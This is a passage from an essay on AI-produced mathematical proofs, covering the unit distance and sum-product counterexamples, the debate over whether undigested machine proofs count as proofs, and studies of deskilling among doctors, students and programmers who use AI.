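The improvement comes from letting the number of coordinates, *f*, grow. Suppose a system with *f* coordinates gives 100<sup>*f*</sup> points, each with 2<sup>*f*</sup> others at distance 1. The number of pairs is then half of 200<sup>*f*</sup>, or roughly *n*<sup>1.15</sup>, however large *f* becomes. The actual exponent in the simplified proof is much smaller, about 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

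The nine mathematicians met several of Tao's implicit goals. The model had kept track of many primes at once, and Will Sawin noticed that one was enough. The group traced the main ideas to earlier papers, some of which the AI's write-up had not properly cited. Sawin also explained why people had probably missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number system and take more and more of its points. This gives the same bound whichever system you pick, so nothing suggests trying a sequence of ever larger systems. He also found serious obstacles to using the idea on two related problems, which may save others time.

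*An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) soon improved the construction, and *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new exponent as about 1.014. With that exponent, the extra factor *n*<sup>ε</sup> reaches 2 at about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> points, whereas with the earlier exponent *n* would need about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> digits for the factor to reach 2.

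Before the end of May, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) had disproved another conjecture that Erdős helped to formulate. Adding every pair of numbers from 1 to *n* gives few different sums, but multiplying them gives many different products. Powers of 2 give many different sums but few different products. The conjecture was that every set of *n* numbers produces close to *n*² different sums or close to *n*² different products. According to Aaronson, people did almost all the work on this counterexample, but the AI's earlier one directly inspired them. Tao published his own account, *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), in July.

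Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the counterexample taught anyone something about geometry. It showed that deep number theory has more to contribute to geometry than people suspected, but it introduced none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

It was also an unusually easy case. The problem was famous, and OpenAI contacted the experts before announcing the result. Victor Wang, one of the nine, notes that the argument takes a few pages and needs only early graduate-level number theory. He thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer.

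### Who explains a result that someone has already claimed

An explanation is much less likely to appear if nobody arranges for one in advance, a problem Tao calls an incentive gap. Suppose an AI system formalizes the classification of finite simple groups in a million lines of tangled code, from which people learn only that the theorem is true. Someone could still write a clear, modular version with simpler proofs, but far fewer people would volunteer, because credit in mathematics goes mostly to whoever proves a result first. Those who did volunteer would be tempted to copy parts of the AI's code. An AI proof could therefore leave a field worse off in one respect, by removing the incentive to write a better proof.

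This can happen without AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He had already left academia to found a company and never wrote the proof down. He hoped a younger mathematician would, but came to think that by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

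Bessis had a more encouraging experience with an unfinished preprint that lacked hundreds of pages of routine detail. Other people later supplied much of it in a 700-page book. They had a reason to fill the gaps because they could use the preprint's definitions in their own work. Researchers may likewise explain AI results that they need.

DeMillo and Lipton think Tao exaggerates how much mathematicians care about being first. They point out that Erdős and Atle Selberg won admiration for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after others had proved it. A questioner at Stanford raised a similar case, Szemerédi's theorem about patterns in sets of whole numbers, whose difficult first proof led to more illuminating ones. Tao agreed that mathematicians have always digested results this way, but he worried that AI might produce 10 or 100 results of that importance while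 the number of people able to digest them stayed the same.

As a rough estimate, the 372 results in OpenAI's October release would need 3,348 people at the unit distance paper's rate of nine people per result. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, puts the US academic research community in mathematics at roughly 8,000. Many results would need fewer than nine people, and one person could work on several. But some of the proofs are far longer than a few pages, and most of the problems are less likely to attract volunteers than a favourite of Erdős's.

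### Whether an unread proof is a proof

Tao considers an undigested proof unfinished. DeMillo and Lipton go further and argue that a machine-made proof nobody can read "fails to function as a proof at all". Their argument extends a 1979 paper they wrote with the computer scientist Alan Perlis. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work. On this view, a proof is a message from one person to others, so the process can't start if nobody can read it.

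DeMillo and Lipton argue that a proof is effectively useless if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it, even if the definitions are perfect and the software is flawless. They also object to unreliable definitions and buggy software, but this argument doesn't depend on those objections.

They too propose a talk as the test. The American Mathematical Society accepts nearly all reasonable proposals for short talks at its meetings, so an AI company could choose one theorem and send someone to explain it and answer questions. The unit distance result would surely pass this test.

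The mathematician William Thurston made a gentler version of the argument in his 1990s essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) quotes his account of the four-colour theorem, which says four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a huge computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, and that they were unhappy because the calculation didn't help them understand why it was true.

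Bessis shares Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, and his own unfinished preprint illustrates this. Its main theorem was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to state, so counting only theorems would miss most of what he contributed.

Thurston and Bessis make a good case that understanding is the main thing mathematicians produce, but a proof that nobody understands can still be useful. Some results exist only to be looked up. Tao gives the example of explicit number theory, which works out the exact constants in known bounds. Improving one constant means recalculating many others, much as cells update in a spreadsheet. Nobody needs insight into each new value, and he thinks this work is ideal for AI. DeMillo and Lipton also accept machine-checked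 proofs as they accept long, boring calculations, which suggests that they don't consider such proofs useless.

### What people can do with a bare verdict

DeMillo and Lipton complain that a machine-checked proof gives a reader a single bit of information, verified or not verified. The unit distance problem shows that one bit can be very valuable. In his comments on it, Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. His first hint for this problem, to look for a counterexample, is one bit, but he values it at more than one because nearly everyone believed Erdős's conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered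 trying to disprove it.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes the same group could have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. In her view, announcing only that the conjecture was false might have been enough for people to find an understandable disproof.

Confirming a result is worth less when people already expected it to be true. Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis long before November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that AI had already proved a weaker version with most of the same consequences for number theory. Much of the full proof's remaining value is therefore in its ideas. He expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct those ideas for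 themselves, which will probably take years.

Learning that a conjecture is true can settle other questions, even when the answer was expected. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) discusses OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which came with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the best known approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. Researchers can now stop looking for fast algorithms that do so, without reading the proof, unless they hope to prove that P = NP. DeMillo and Lipton reply that theorems of the form "if the conjecture is true, then ..." were valid all along. That is correct, but someone deciding what to work on next needs to know whether the conjecture is true.

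Aaronson's post also gives the case for publishing results before anyone understands them. He argues that AI companies need not leave open problems for mathematicians to enjoy solving, because anyone may try a problem and nobody has explained how holding back would benefit the public. He admits that almost nobody had yet understood any of the October proofs. But he has no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 results, they would find new uses for them, some practical.

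AI can also help people reach that point. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found OpenAI's paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked Astra what one central component was for, it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. She knew the subject well enough to judge whether the answer was reasonable. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists, and knowing that the conjecture is true gives her a better reason to look for it.

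Tao's warning about misleading explanations still applies, but the talk test offers some protection. If a person has to answer an audience's questions without help, it doesn't matter much whether they learned the proof from a colleague or a chatbot. An AI system may also leave a better record of its work than a human author. The unit distance group could read the model's written reasoning, including the many ideas it tried and dropped. Published papers usually leave out such ideas.

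Tao says that a field can't progress if it can't use a proof. The most radical reply is that people don't need to understand the results, because AI can use them. AI has already built on proofs that people had not digested, as in OpenAI's solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Aaronson acknowledges this possibility, saying that his argument for human understanding assumes you aren't happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well.

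Braverman is not happy to accept verified results that nobody understands. He argues that AI can help people explore mathematics but can't decide what matters to them, and that people can't govern a world run largely by machines if they defer blindly to the machines' output. His argument requires enough people to understand enough mathematics to notice when something is wrong, though they don't need to understand every theorem.

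### Whether people who only check will check worse

Dividing the work may gradually make people worse at checking. Braverman says that mathematicians developed their judgement by doing mathematics for years. In the unit distance group, for example, OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used, and Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to build a counterexample himself. If AI does most of the proving, fewer people will have such experience.

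Several mathematicians share this worry. Klowden and Tao write that many students turn to AI almost immediately for their coursework and get correct answers without developing lasting skills or intuition. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist, warned in Quanta Magazine that mathematicians risk losing the direct experience of understanding. These are informed opinions, and the measurements come from other sources.

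The closest evidence of experts losing a checking skill comes from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

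That is a large drop for experienced doctors in so short a time, and loss of skill may not explain all of it. The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random. The clinics also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

Two randomized experiments tested whether AI keeps people from acquiring skills in the first place. In one of them, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students mathematics practice problems. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on these problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. A second version of the chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers and largely avoided the harm.

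In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. That gap is the most worrying result if people are expected to supervise AI's work, although the quiz came right after a short task and didn't measure effects over a career. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things tended to score better than those who just had it write the code, but they may have been more interested in learning.

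None of these studies followed research mathematicians, and the AI systems they tested are now old. Newer systems could teach better, or they could leave people with even less reason to struggle with a problem. Still, the studies give us reason to doubt that people will stay good at checking while AI does the rest of the research.

Universities could respond by making students do some of the work themselves. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want hiring and graduate education to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, and less on papers alone. This would apply Tao's test to people as well as proofs. It would also take a lot of time from the experts who are already in demand to review AI proofs.

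Teachers could also train students directly in checking. Tao describes a Harvard class that worked together on a prompt to help an AI system solve an old final exam. One team wrote test problems, another worked on the prompt, and a third evaluated the answers. The AI eventually solved about half the exam. Tao thought the students learned a lot, but he cited no comparison with students who had solved the problems themselves.
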